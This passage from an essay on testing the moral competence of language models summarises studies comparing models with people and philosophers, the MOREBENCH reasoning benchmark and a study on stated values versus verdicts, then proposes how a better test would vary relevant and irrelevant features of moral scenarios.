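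Kilov and colleagues compared six models with ordinary people and professional philosophers on several skills, including identifying morally relevant features, weighing them, and recognising when more information is needed. In their first experiment, which used standard scenarios, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. In the second, they used new scenarios that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people.

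According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by Kilov's research group, GPT-4o outscored people on four of the five skills in the first experiment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the models that had trouble finding the relevant features in the second experiment. Both models are now old, so the results are better evidence about the tests than about what current systems can do.

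*MOREBENCH* (2025) tests more recent models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and scores their reasoning instead of their verdicts. Its 1,000 scenarios average 195 words. For each one, experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, the largest group of which concerns identifying the relevant considerations. To check that the scoring didn't favour one conclusion, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite answers to the same dilemmas. These scored almost equally, at 0.53 and 0.55. MINT Lab reports that models met 77.5% of the criteria on avoiding harm but 41.5% of those on explaining how the considerations fit together.

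A model could still list the right considerations even if they had no effect on its decision, which is a version of the facsimile problem. MINT Lab describes a study by José Luiz Nunes and colleagues that found this kind of gap in GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The values the models endorsed in the abstract explained between 1% and 10% of the variation in their verdicts on concrete cases. For people the figure was between 17% and 38%, which is about what McDowell would expect if people's general principles captured only part of what guides their judgement.

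### Designing a better test

A test of moral dispositions has to vary morally relevant and irrelevant features separately, as Haas and colleagues recommend. The irrelevant changes should include the narrator's mood and which of the two men is asking, as well as trivial details and answer formats. Irrelevant additions should be as long as relevant ones, so that extra text alone can't explain the result.

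Everything else has to stay the same. Paul's version and John's version must report the same facts, even if each man tells them from his own side. The model must be able to answer that nobody was at fault. The researchers should test the same version of the system through the same interface, and repeat some questions unchanged to measure how much the answers vary on their own.

The results would then consist of at least two numbers. Suppose the probability that machine A criticises John falls by 0.30 when it learns that Paul never helped him, and by 0.28 when John is asking. For machine B, the figures are 0.15 and 0.02. A test that measured only sensitivity to what Paul did would rank A higher. But there is a stronger case that B disapproves of ingratitude, because A responds almost as much to who is asking as to what Paul did.

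The test should also include features that count in favour of helping someone in one case and against it in another. If friendship makes a machine more critical of John for refusing to carry boxes, it should also make the machine more critical of him for sitting on the panel that gives Paul a job. A machine that had only learned that friends should favour each other would get the second case wrong.

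Close relationships need separate treatment because thoughtful people disagree about how much a person may do for their family. The researchers could check whether a machine is even-handed without deciding which answer is right. If it would accept a user smuggling medicine for her own child, it should also accept a stranger doing so for his, and it should give the same answer when the customs officer asks.
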